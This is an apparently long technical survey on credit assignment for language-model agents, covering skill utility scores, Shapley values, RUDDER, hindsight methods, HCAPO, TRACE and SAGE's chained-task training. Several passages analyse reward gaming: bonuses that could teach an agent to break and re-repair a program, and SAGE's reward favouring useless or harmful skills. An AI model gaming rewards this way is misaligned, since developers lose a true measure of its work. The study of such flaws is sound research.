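A trainer who already runs each task several times can estimate a skill's effect without a separate control run by showing the skill in a random selection of the runs and withholding it from the others. As in the paired code studies, the task's difficulty cancels out because the runs being compared attempt the same task. If the trainer randomizes each skill independently, skills that happen to appear together won't consistently skew each other's estimates.

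In SpatialCraft, the agent makes four runs at each task, and each relevant tip appears in two of them. The difference for task i is

δᵢ = success rate with the tip − success rate without it

and the *contrastive utility score* is

U = (sum of the δᵢ) / (2 + n)

where n is the number of tasks compared. The 2 in the denominator acts like two extra tasks on which the tip had no effect, which pulls scores based on little evidence towards zero. For example, differences of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 on three tasks average 0.33 but give a score of 0.2. After at least three comparisons, the system discards tips with scores of zero or below. If a tip belongs to a particular skill and scores at least 0.2, the system writes it into that skill.

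Liu and colleagues tested the score by removing tips from the finished collection. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered accuracy on one benchmark by 4.6 points, compared with 2.0 for a random fifth. Removing the fifth with the highest plain success rates lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, so choosing tips by success rate was hardly better than chance at finding the useful ones.

With only three comparisons, though, a tip that raises success from 50% to 60% on every task has about a 47% chance of scoring zero or below at its first check, even if each comparison includes two runs with the tip and two without. The system must therefore be discarding some useful tips. But when Liu and colleagues restored a random sample of the discarded tips, accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so as a group those tips did more harm than good.

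Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, handle this uncertainty explicitly. Their system, TrackRL, randomises skills within GRPO groups while it trains the agent. Each group g gives a difference d, the success rate with the skill minus the rate without it, and a weight

w = n₊n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of runs with and without the skill. Eight runs split evenly get a weight of 2, while a split of seven to one gets 0.875. The skill's utility u and its standard error over G groups are

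u = Σwd / Σw

SE(u) = √[Σw(d − u)² / ((G − 1)Σw)]

With equal weights, differences of 0.5, 0 and 0.25 give a utility of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.14. TrackRL gives older comparisons less weight because the agent changes as it learns.

TrackRL removes a skill as harmful only when its utility plus a multiple of the standard error is below zero. One skill that survived had a utility of 0.07 after 310 comparisons. An effect that small would rarely be detectable in a few runs.

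### What a utility near zero can mean

Suppose the agent succeeds on 30% of tasks with or without one skill, and on 95% with or without another. Both skills have a utility of zero. The first may be useless, while the agent may have learned to do what the second describes without reading it.

To separate these cases, Zhu and colleagues track *mastery*, the agent's success rate when the system selects a skill but withholds it. TrackRL retires a skill when its utility is zero or below and its mastery is clearly high, both in absolute terms and relative to how well the agent does on that type of task with no such skills. Zhu and colleagues include the relative test because a high success rate may just mean that the tasks are easy. They apply this rule only to skills that guide a whole task, since an agent can often recover from missing advice about a single step.

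Mastery still doesn't show where the ability came from. In one of their examples, a skill's estimated mastery rose from 0.5 to 0.97 while its utility stayed at zero. Every estimate starts at 0.5 regardless of what the agent can already do, so some of that rise may reflect an ability the agent already had. If utility had been positive for a while and then declined, that would be better evidence that the agent had learned from the skill.

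Withholding a skill shows what it adds for the current agent, but not what the agent has already learned from it. To measure that, a trainer needs to compare the agent with one trained without the skills. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. With no skills available at test time, the agent trained with TrackRL succeeded on 72.7% of tasks of familiar kinds, compared with 58.6% for ordinary GRPO. A version that never removed skills reached only 53.1%, so training with a growing library wasn't enough. If a developer paid a skill's author according to how much the skill currently helps, the payments would stop once the agent had learned what the skill teaches.

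A skill's effect can also average zero because it helps with some tasks and harms others. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated consumer apps, by running 15 development tasks with 12 random selections from a skill library. One skill was an instruction to check that names in a note matched the agent's contacts before requesting payments. Its average effect was −3 percentage points, but its estimated effect was +50 points on tasks about shared expenses, where names could be ambiguous, and −67 points on tasks in a single app, where the check distracted the agent.

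Those two estimates are rough. Each compares about five runs with the skill and seven without, which gives a standard deviation of up to 29 points. They are also the extremes across 15 tasks. Wang and colleagues also report that more than 90% of the skills had effects that varied by over 40 points between tasks, but noise of this size could produce much of that spread.

Their stronger evidence comes from using the estimates to decide which skills to hide from the agent. For each new task, they averaged a skill's estimated effects over the eight most similar development tasks and hid the skill if the average was too negative. This raised GPT-5.1's success rate on AppWorld's standard test by about 7.5 points. When they instead hid the skills with the highest estimates, performance fell by 4.7 points, so the benefit did not come merely from giving the agent less to read.

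A skill's value therefore depends on which later tasks use it. A reward based on average effect would be zero for the contact-checking skill, although a version restricted to shared expenses might earn a large reward. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite such skills with explicit conditions, and kept a rewrite only if the library did at least as well on the development tasks.

### When contributions overlap or depend on each other

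Removing one contribution while keeping the rest gives what researchers who train teams of agents call a *difference reward*:

Dᵢ = G(all contributions) − G(all contributions except i)

where G is the team's score. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, traces the idea to a 1999 paper by Wolpert and Tumer. Moghaddasi's simulator can restore any moment of a fire and replay it with the same random events but without one agent's action. Eight agents that trained on difference rewards had an average burn score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% when all of them received the team's reward (lower is better). Difference rewards won in all eight pairs of training runs.

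The estimate depends on what replaces the missing contribution. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes replacing an agent's action with a default one, and warns that the choice of default can cause problems. The paired code studies involved the same choice, and used human code as the reference. Removing a contribution can also put the rest of the system in a situation it never trained for. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents describe regions of an image and another combines their findings. The reward for a regional agent partly measured how well the combining agent handled a missing description, and a simple shared reward worked better.

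Even a perfect removal test can give misleading credit when contributions interact. Suppose an agent makes two fixes, A and B, and the share of tasks that succeed rises from 50% to 70%. In one case, either fix alone would have produced the full gain, perhaps because A corrects the program's date reader and B converts dates before they reach it. In another case, the gain requires both fixes, perhaps because A adds a time zone to each record and B makes the program use it.

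| | Neither fix | A only | B only | Both | Removal credit for each | Shapley credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 10 |
| Both are necessary | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 20 | 10 |

Together, the fixes add 20 points in both cases, but the removal credits add up to 0 in the first and 40 in the second. A developer who deleted everything with a credit of zero would delete both redundant fixes and lose the whole gain.

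The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the gain among the contributions. Each contribution gets the average change it makes when added to those before it, taken over every order in which they could have arrived. If either fix is enough, A adds 20 points when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If both are necessary, it adds 0 when it comes first and 20 when it comes second. A's Shapley value is 10 points in both cases.

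For n contributions, the value of contribution i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of contributions in S, and v is the success rate with that set in place. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The credits always add up to the total gain.

Random withholding gives the same answer as Shapley here if each fix independently has a 50% chance of being present. A's effect is then an equal average of its effects with and without B, which is 10 in both cases. The two methods differ with more contributions. If any one of three fixes is enough, random withholding gives each fix 5 points, because a fix matters only in the quarter of runs where both others are absent. These credits add up to 15, while Shapley gives each fix 6.7, for the full total of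 20.

An equal division can still be a poor incentive. If fix A is already in place and is enough on its own, fix B adds nothing, yet the Shapley value gives B half the credit and so rewards duplicate work. Crediting each fix for what it changes on arrival avoids this, but gives nothing to the first of two fixes that are both necessary. A rollback reward has the same problem, so it could discourage an agent from laying the groundwork for a later improvement, which a reward for lasting improvements should encourage. Shapley credit is therefore more useful for rewarding groundwork and deciding what to keep, while credit on arrival is better at discouraging duplicates.

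*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) adds the condition that an action should get less credit if the policy would have taken it anyway. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) applies Shapley values to a group of attempts at the same problem. Attempts that follow the same line of reasoning split its value equally, so a duplicate earns less than an attempt whose reasoning is unique.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, built artificial skills with redundant and complementary parts. Removing one part at a time failed in the way the table shows, while their version of the Shapley value recovered the right pattern. On four real skills, the credits it assigned added up to between 95% and 104% of the measured gain. This close match mainly checks that the estimates are consistent, because the changes from adding parts in any one order must add up to the difference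 between the start and the end. It doesn't show that each part received the right share.

In a more practical test, Li and colleagues used the credits to guide an editor that cut the skills to 69% of their original length on average. Performance fell by an average of 1.3 points, but the confidence interval for each benchmark extends to a loss of at least 5 points.

### The cost of Shapley values

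With n contributions, there are 2ⁿ possible sets to test. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated exact values for skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps, which required testing 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions. They ran each version on three tasks, so the longest skill took 6,144 runs. They also present a method that tests at most 3n² versions, or 363 for the 11-step skill, and concentrates on steps whose effects are still uncertain.

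Sampling a few orders avoids testing every set of parts, but it still takes many runs. Li and colleagues give the example of a skill with 50 parts, 40 tasks and ten orders. They test each order twice, once with the missing parts deleted and once with neutral text of the same length in their place, because a shorter prompt can itself affect performance. This takes 40,800 runs. Using eight tasks per order and stopping once the score is close to the full skill's score reduces the total to about 1,900.

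Some trainers use removal instead of Shapley estimates because it takes less computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), for example, removes one language-model agent at a time, which takes only a few extra evaluations per task. A trainer could use removal for routine updates and save Shapley estimates for contributions that seem to overlap or depend on each other.

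Some sets also make no sense to test. If a skill refers to a script, testing it with the reference but without the script measures how the agent copes with broken instructions. Li and colleagues therefore test only sets in which every part still has what it depends on. The SkillShapley study warns that when each step in a chain needs the one before, a step may get a high value simply because the process fails without it.

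### Outcomes that nobody can rerun

Suppose an agent repairs a fault that could have taken a payment service offline, and the service then runs without trouble for a year. Nobody can rerun that year without the repair. Nobody can say for certain, either, whether the repair prevented an outage on any particular day. But developers can estimate how many outages it should prevent on average:

outages prevented per year = triggers per year × (chance of an outage per trigger without the repair − chance with it)

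Developers can use logs to count how often the trigger occurs, and stage failures on test copies to estimate the chance of an outage with and without the repair. Suppose the trigger is a database overload that happens twice a year, and a staged overload brings down the old version in 12 of 20 trials and the repaired version in 1 of 20. The repair then prevents an estimated 2 × (0.60 − 0.05), or 1.1, outages a year. This estimate relies on the staged overload resembling a real one, and it leaves out triggers the developers didn't think of.

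If a company runs many similar services, it can apply the repair to a random half of them first and compare outages. This tests the repair under real conditions, but rare events require a lot of data. To reliably detect a fall in the monthly risk of an outage from 2% to 1%, the company would need about 2,300 service-months in each group. It could collect that much data for a standard repair across hundreds of services, but not for a repair to one unusual program. Comparing teams that chose the repair with teams that didn't is easier, but, as with the Du Pont plants, the teams keener to adopt it may have done better anyway.

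A developer could also train a model on past records to predict what would have happened without the repair. Such a model may overstate what the repair changed, even if it predicts overall results well. In Moghaddasi's wildfire study, four trained critics accounted for about 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replay.

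A critic can forecast outcomes accurately and still be wrong about the small difference that one action makes, because most of the outcome may depend on the state of the fire and on chance. It also learns only from the action an agent took at each moment, with no data on what any of the other 19 would have done. A model of outages would have the same difficulty if its records contained few similar faults that nobody repaired. Before using its estimates as rewards, developers could stage some failures with and without the repair and check whether the model predicts the difference.

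## Tracing a late reward back to the action that earned it

The simplest way to teach an agent to make lasting repairs is to include rewards from later tasks in the return, so that attempts with a repair score higher on average. This works in principle, but it can take an enormous number of attempts.

### Why a late reward teaches slowly

Suppose a trainer compares two actions by running each one n times and then giving the agent later tasks, which are independent and succeed half the time. If the trainer counts m later tasks per run, and the better action adds G successes on average, the gain equals two standard errors when

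n = 2m / G²

| Later tasks counted | Tasks that gain 3 points | Total gain G | Runs of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 2,222 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 222 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 22,222 |

Even with this many runs, the measured difference would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to 80%, the power used earlier for the 10-point difference, would take about twice as many runs.

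Counting more tasks makes a repair easier to detect if it helps on all of them, but harder to detect if it helps on only one, because the other nine results add only noise. If the trainer knew which task the repair affected, 2,222 runs would again be enough. Much of the research on credit assignment therefore aims to identify which results to ignore when judging a particular action.

A long run also contains many actions that could have earned the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites one setup in which agents working on SWE-bench tasks averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO gives all those tokens the same advantage.

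### Discounting and learned values

Discounting is the oldest way to assign credit for a late reward. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a rule of thumb in which each reward reinforces recent actions more than older ones. The credit for an action k steps before the reward is weighted by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor.

In the last row of the table, a discount factor of 0.9 per task cuts the number of runs needed from 22,222 to about 10,300 if the gain comes in the first later task, but raises it to about 68,500 if the gain comes in the tenth. Discounting reduces noise by giving less weight to later tasks, so it undervalues benefits that arrive late. Averaging more attempts can't correct this bias, and at 0.9 the patch scores higher than the date repair however many the trainer averages.

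A learned value function can reduce noise without that assumption. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward, and the critic network in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates it. When an action takes the agent from s to s′ and earns reward r, the *temporal-difference error* is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The trainer moves V(s) a small step in the direction of δ, and can also use δ as an estimate of the action's advantage. Suppose there is no discounting and the repair raises the success rate on each of ten later tasks from 50% to 53%. The faulty program then has a value of 5.0 expected successes, and the repaired one 5.3. If the critic's estimates matched these values, the trainer could credit the repair with 0.3 immediately, regardless of chance outcomes in the ten tasks.

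The critic first has to learn the difference, though. It helps that the critic can pool all attempts that ended with a repaired program, whatever commands led there. But each update carries information back only from the next state, so information about a late reward is slow to reach the action that caused it. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates needed to correct the resulting bias grows exponentially with the delay.

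Many trainers therefore mix the critic's forecast with the rewards that followed. *Generalized advantage estimation* adds up the temporal-difference errors after an action, weighting the one l steps later by (γλ)ˡ. It relies entirely on the critic for later rewards when λ is 0 and uses the recorded rewards when λ is 1. For values in between, λ shrinks the weight on later errors with distance, as discounting does.

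A critic also can't pass credit back correctly through a state that hides which action led to it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two actions lead to different states that look identical to the agent. A critic learning from the next state gives both states the same average value, so both actions get the same credit. This is a serious problem for rewarding lasting improvements, because the next task often starts in a fresh session whose opening prompt is the same whether an earlier agent patched the date fault or repaired it.

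### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A trainer can also add rewards for progress, such as a bonus for removing the cause of a fault. A careless bonus can teach the agent to break the program and repair it again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The trainer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays

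F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Adding F never changes which policy is best, whatever the potential. They also proved that any other form of added bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the trainer knows more about the task.

The guarantee holds because the potentials of the intermediate states cancel when the bonuses are added up. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of the bonuses is γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). The agent can't change where it starts, so if every ending has a potential of zero, every attempt gets the same total bonus, and the agent gains nothing by breaking the date reader and repairing it again.

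The guarantee also limits how well shaping can encourage lasting improvements. If the original reward stops when the task ends and a quick patch earns more of it than a repair, the patch will still earn more after shaping. A repaired program might have a potential of 5, but shaping subtracts that 5 when the episode ends. A trainer could let the agent keep the 5, which would favour the repair, but this would change the goal, and the agent would learn to raise whatever Φ measures.

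### Moving the reward to where the forecast changed

Shaping leaves the original reward at the end, so learning can still be very slow, according to Arjona-Medina and colleagues. RUDDER moves the reward itself. A network trains on completed episodes to predict the final return at every step, from everything that has happened so far. Each action then receives the change in the prediction:

credit for step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

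Suppose the network gives an attempt at the nightly job a 50% chance of passing. Its forecast rises to 80% when the agent locates the fault, stays there when the agent lists a directory, and reaches 95% after the edit. The three actions get credits of 0.30, 0 and 0.15, and the remaining 0.05 arrives when the tests pass. These credits and the initial 0.50, which every attempt at this job gets, add up to the original reward of 1.

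Because the total is unchanged, the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions make learning faster. Ideally, an action's immediate credit reflects its whole effect, so the trainer can compare actions by averaging their credits. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning and reward shaping on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. RUDDER also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards came late.

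If the final state shows that the tests pass, the network can predict the return from that state alone and give no credit to the repair that earned it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. The predicted return can also rise through luck, as when the agent opens a log file and finds that the fault is simple. Opening the log then gets credit for how easy the fault was. Moghaddasi's wildfire critics had a similar weakness.

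### Comparing probabilities before and after the outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues reversed the direction of prediction. A value function predicts outcomes from actions, while *hindsight credit assignment* estimates which action the agent took from how things turned out. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and h(a | s, outcome) the probability that it took a, given the outcome. By Bayes' rule,

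h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

A ratio of 1 means the action did not change the chance of this outcome, and a ratio above 1 means it made the outcome more likely.

Suppose the agent repairs the date fault in 20% of attempts and patches it in the other 80%. The next five tasks all run without the fault after every repair and after 16.8% of patches, or after 33.4% of attempts overall. Of the attempts followed by five fault-free tasks, 59.8% began with a repair. The ratio is therefore 59.8 / 20, or about 3, for the repair and 40.2 / 80, or about 0.5, for the patch.

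The original method uses a later state or the total return as the outcome. In the version based on states, a reward Rₖ that arrives k steps later adds

(h / π − 1) × γᵏRₖ

to the estimate of the action's advantage. Rewards with a ratio of 1 drop out, which is how nine irrelevant tasks could disappear from the calculation. A single recorded outcome also updates the estimate for every action the agent could have taken, including the ones it didn't take.

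The trainer still has to learn h from data. Suppose the agent repairs and patches equally often, and later success is 53% after a repair and 50% after a patch. Then 51.5% of the successes began with a repair. Telling 51.5% from 50% takes thousands of attempts, just as before, so hindsight saves few attempts when the trainer studies one action in isolation. It can save many if the model of h learns a pattern that holds across many faults and programs, for example that changes to date handling don't affect tasks about page layout.

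### From later states to later rewards

Meulemans and colleagues found a serious flaw in using states as outcomes. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the final state shows exactly which actions the agent took. The hindsight probability is then 1 for each of those actions and 0 for the rest, so every action taken looks essential. The method becomes equivalent to REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that credits each action with all the reward that follows it. A code repository is an extreme case, since even renaming a variable changes its state.

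Their alternative, *counterfactual contribution analysis* (COCOA), uses the reward as the outcome, or a description of whatever produced it. The contribution of action a to outcome u is

w(s, a, u) = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

In the example above, w is about +2 for the repair and −0.5 for the patch. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these weights give the right update on average if u contains everything needed to predict the reward. In a simplified setting, they also prove that using the reward alone gives the least noise. They tested COCOA on a task where the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door. COCOA kept performing well as the distance between key and door grew, while the original hindsight method and other baselines got worse.

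When several later tasks each give a reward of 1, the reward alone doesn't identify which task it came from. Meulemans and colleagues found that describing the reward's source is crucial in this case. For a software agent, the description u might be "the agent passed a task involving dates" instead of "the agent passed a task".

COCOA has its own problem with noise because it reweights later rewards but not the one that comes immediately after an action. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, built a 50-step task with random rewards along the way, in which only the first action matters. COCOA learned slowly even with perfect hindsight probabilities, and reweighting the immediate rewards too made learning much faster. They also found that an ordinary critic still works better when useful feedback comes soon after the action.

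These weights are better suited to training than to rewarding past work. If an agent always repairs, then h and π are both 1 and the repair gets no credit, however much good it did. That is fine for training, because there is nothing left to change, but it would be a poor way to decide which repairs were worth keeping. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* lists COCOA as a method that can give zero credit to an action that caused the result. It also lists COCOA's credits as ones that, unlike Shapley values, needn't add up to the total return.

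### What has carried over to language-model agents

Zhang's survey, first posted in April 2026 and updated to the end of July, covers 69 papers on language models, 56 of which propose a method of assigning credit. Most of the older ideas reappear in the survey. AgentPRM trains a critic with temporal-difference updates on whole turns, and reportedly used data eight times as efficiently as an approach that estimates each step's value by sampling continuations. SPA-RL adapts RUDDER by training a small network to estimate progress, and credits each step with the increase in that estimate.

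Hindsight is harder to transfer because a language model's action is a piece of text, and nobody can list all the alternatives. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduced a method called HCAPO in March that uses the agent's own model to estimate the hindsight probabilities:

1. The agent makes a group of attempts at a task, as in GRPO.
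2. The trainer adds the successful outcome to the prompt and has the model score the actions it already took. An action's score is roughly the average probability of its tokens.
3. The trainer divides each score by the average score in the same attempt, and limits the result to a fixed range.
4. This ratio multiplies the discounted final reward. The trainer standardises the product across the group and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, it removes any negative correction.

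Scoring existing text is much cheaper than generating it, so the extra pass took only about 8.3% of training time.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, which dates from July, took a different route for search agents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the initial model calculates how probable the known correct answer is, given everything the agent has found. Let dₖ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, plus a small constant. The next call earns

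δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

so a call that halves d earns about 0.69, and a useless search earns nothing. The credits add up to log(d₀ / d_T), where T is the number of calls, and the agent can't raise the total by padding the search. TRACE then averages each call's credit with that of the next two, because a search often pays off only when the agent opens a page it found. It adds the result to the GRPO advantage with a lower weight.

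This resembles potential-based reward shaping, with the predictability of the answer as the potential. But attempts can end at different potentials, so shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same doesn't apply. The reward for a correct final answer has to keep training directed at correct answers.

The table shows success rates or accuracy in percent. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and BrowseComp-Plus is a set of difficult questions that require searching a fixed collection of documents. GiGPO is a competing method that compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

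| Benchmark and model | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 (HCAPO) |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 (HCAPO) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | 30.0 | 27.7 | 35.6 (TRACE) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | 36.4 | 33.0 | 42.6 (TRACE) |

Finer credit clearly helps on these tasks, but it is less clear that hindsight is the reason. HCAPO leads GiGPO by at most a point, which is well within the variation between training runs. GiGPO did worse than GRPO on search, perhaps because search agents rarely return to exactly the same state. Software agents would have that problem too.

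HCAPO's calculation also departs from its theory, which divides an action's hindsight probability by its original probability. HCAPO never calculates the original probability and divides by the attempt's average hindsight score instead. Suppose an attempt consists of a directory listing, which the model scores at 0.9 both with and without the outcome, and a repair, whose score rises from 0.2 without the outcome to 0.6 with it. The true ratios are 1 for the listing and 3 for the repair. HCAPO divides 0.9 and 0.6 by their average of 0.75 and gets 1.2 and 0.8, so the routine listing gets more credit than the repair.

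*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, October 2026) pointed out the missing calculation and added it. Its 1.5B model reached 96.35% on ALFWorld and 79.43% on WebShop, 9 and 11 points above HCAPO at the same size. The corrected ratio may account for little of this improvement, because RELACE also compares actions from matching states, as GiGPO does, and the HCAPO figures come from the earlier paper. RELACE describes its weights as a measure of relevance in retrospect and doesn't claim that they measure what an action caused.

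TRACE's comparisons are more reliable because Tao and colleagues trained all the methods on the same data with the same tools. But they tested individual design choices with single training runs, which is common in this field. Only 10 of the 42 papers in Zhang's audit reported repeated training. TRACE is also sensitive to how far credit spreads. With the longest window tested, its accuracy fell to 28.9%, below plain GRPO.

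TRACE also needs a short answer that the trainer knows in advance, as with a search question. A task like "leave this program in good shape for next month" has no such answer.

### When the benefit comes in another episode

All these methods divide credit within one recorded attempt. Zhang reports that researchers have tested them mostly on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, although TRACE allows up to 60 tool calls. Even at that length, how to assign credit for using memory remains an open problem, because a stored fact may look useless at turn 5 and prove critical at turn 25.

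A trainer could join the records of several episodes into one long attempt and apply the same formulas. But a repair helps later agents through persistent state, and a later agent may benefit from a repaired file without ever opening it. The later agent's record then doesn't show the repair, because nothing went wrong. The trainer would need to log which episode last changed each file, note or skill, and which later runs depended on it.

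Even a complete set of transcripts may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or harmed, as Zhang shows with a mathematical example. Applied to the date fault, suppose half the faults are serious and half trivial, the agent repairs the serious ones and patches the trivial ones, and every later task passes. The transcripts don't include how serious each fault was. Perhaps patching the serious faults would have led to failures, in which case repairing raises later success by 50 percentage points on average. Or perhaps patches would always have worked and repairing the trivial faults would have broken something, in which case repairing lowers success by 50 points. Both possibilities produce identical transcripts, so no formula applied to the transcripts can distinguish them. Restoring the saved program and trying both actions, as in the paired code studies, can distinguish them.

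Other agents also act between an action and its reward. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies outside noise, long-term effects and the interleaving of several tasks as separate reasons that credit is hard to assign. Work on a shared program has all three. When an agent upgrades a library a week after another agent's repair, the upgrade adds noise if it would have happened anyway. But if the agent upgraded because the repair made it safe to do so, the repair should get part of the credit for the benefit.

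### When a new policy has replaced the old one

By the time the benefit arrives, the developer may have updated the agent many times. The recorded actions then come from a policy that no longer exists, and the records contain too many of the actions it preferred. The standard correction is an *importance weight*,

weight = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which multiplies each recorded result. If the old policy repaired in 10% of cases and the new one does so in 50%, each recorded repair counts five times and each patch 0.56 times. A thousand records then count as 500 repairs and 500 patches, which is the mix the new policy would produce.

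To weight a whole attempt, the trainer has to multiply the weights of all its actions, and the product quickly becomes unstable. Suppose an attempt has 100 decisions between two options. The old policy chose each option half the time, and the new one chooses the first 60% of the time, so the two options have weights of 1.2 and 0.8. An attempt that chose each option 50 times gets a total weight of 0.13, while one that chose the first option 70 times gets about 430. A few unusual attempts therefore dominate the average. A thousand attempts from the old policy carry about as much information as 20 from the new one, and with 200 decisions per attempt they carry less than one.

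PPO and GRPO avoid the long product by giving each token its own weight, which is the ratio they clip. HCAPO and TRACE use the same safeguard. This works when the policy is a few updates old, but it doesn't account for the different states that a very different policy would have reached. SORL, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, calculates the weights for whole turns and damps unreliable updates. Its tests also use a policy that changes during one training run, a much smaller change than replacing a model after three months.

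Weighting can't correct for actions the old policy never tried. It also covers only the agent that made the repair. If the policies of the agents that later worked on the repaired program have changed too, the trainer has to multiply in the weights for their actions.

Hindsight methods have another difficulty because the hindsight probabilities depend on the policy. Ramesh and colleagues note that trainers usually fit these models only to the latest data, since older records are unreliable. But trainers need those older records to credit an action for a lasting improvement. They can avoid most of this problem by grouping related tasks into one chain, so that they can run the later tasks before updating the policy.

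## Training on sequences of related tasks

The most direct way to reward a lasting improvement is to train the agent on chains of tasks instead of single ones. The agent keeps what it wrote during one task when it moves on to the next, and the trainer rewards the earlier work according to how the later tasks go. This gives the agent a reason to influence later episodes, which is intended but can also be dangerous.

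So far, researchers have mostly used chains of tasks to teach agents to keep a *skill library*, a store of reusable procedures that an agent writes and later retrieves. In the studies below, each task starts in its own environment, and only the library carries over from one task to the next. These studies therefore test whether agents can learn to write useful procedures, but not whether they can learn to repair the cause of a fault.

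### A bonus for using earlier skills

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, introduced a method called SAGE in December 2025. Earlier agents with skill libraries mostly relied on instructions in the prompt to decide what to store, and SAGE trains the agent to do it. It uses AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated consumer apps, where tasks come in scenarios of three that share similar instructions. One task might be to message all family members who lack a payment account, and the next to do the same for roommates. Training works as follows:

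1. The trainer picks two tasks from the same scenario, and the agent starts the first with an empty library.
2. The agent writes Python functions, such as one that logs in to an app, and calls them to do the task. Functions that run without errors go into the library.
3. The agent does the second task with those functions available.
4. The trainer runs eight such chains for each pair of tasks and compares their rewards, with a separate group average for the first task and for the second.

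Let r₁ and r₂ be the ordinary rewards for the two tasks, each between 0 and 1. The agent receives

R₁ = r₁ + 1 if both tasks succeed and the second uses a skill from the first

R₂ = r₂ + 1 if the second task succeeds and uses a skill from the first

The bonus in R₁ carries credit back from the second task to the first.

The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, was poor at using a library, so Wang and colleagues first had it imitate 1,129 examples by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows results on AppWorld's standard test, which has 56 scenarios. A scenario counts as complete only if the agent succeeds at all three of its tasks.

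| Training and library | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Imitation, then GRPO, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE, tested with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

SAGE completed 8.9 percentage points more of the scenarios than ordinary GRPO and used 59% fewer tokens. Chain training doesn't explain the lower token use, because GRPO without a library used even fewer tokens after the same imitation stage. The lead in completion is five scenarios out of 56. The figures are averages of three test runs of one trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

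The comparison with an empty library is the best measure of what the stored skills contribute, because the same trained model does the same tasks with and without them. The skills raised the share of completed scenarios by 5.9 points and cut the number of steps by about a quarter, but they raised the share of completed tasks by only 0.6 points, or one task in 168. The agent completed almost the same number of tasks, but its successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios. That would happen if a sound function helps with all three tasks in a scenario and a faulty one makes all three fail. For a developer who cares about the total number of tasks completed, the library's main benefit was reducing the number of steps.

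### Use without benefit

SAGE's bonus depends on whether the agent used a skill in the second task, not on whether the skill made a difference. Suppose the first task always succeeds, and the second succeeds 80% of the time without any skill. In some chains, the agent writes a function that it later calls but doesn't need, so the second task still succeeds 80% of the time. Those chains get an average reward of 1.8 for the first task, while chains without the function get 1. If half the chains in the group include the function, the group average is 1.4, and writing the useless function gets an advantage of +0.4.

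Even a harmful function can increase the reward. If calling it lowers success on the second task to 50%, the chains that wrote it still earn 1.5 for the first task. On the second task, calling it earns an average of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, while ignoring it earns 0.8. With pass-or-fail rewards, calling a skill increases the average reward as long as it cuts the chance of success by less than half.

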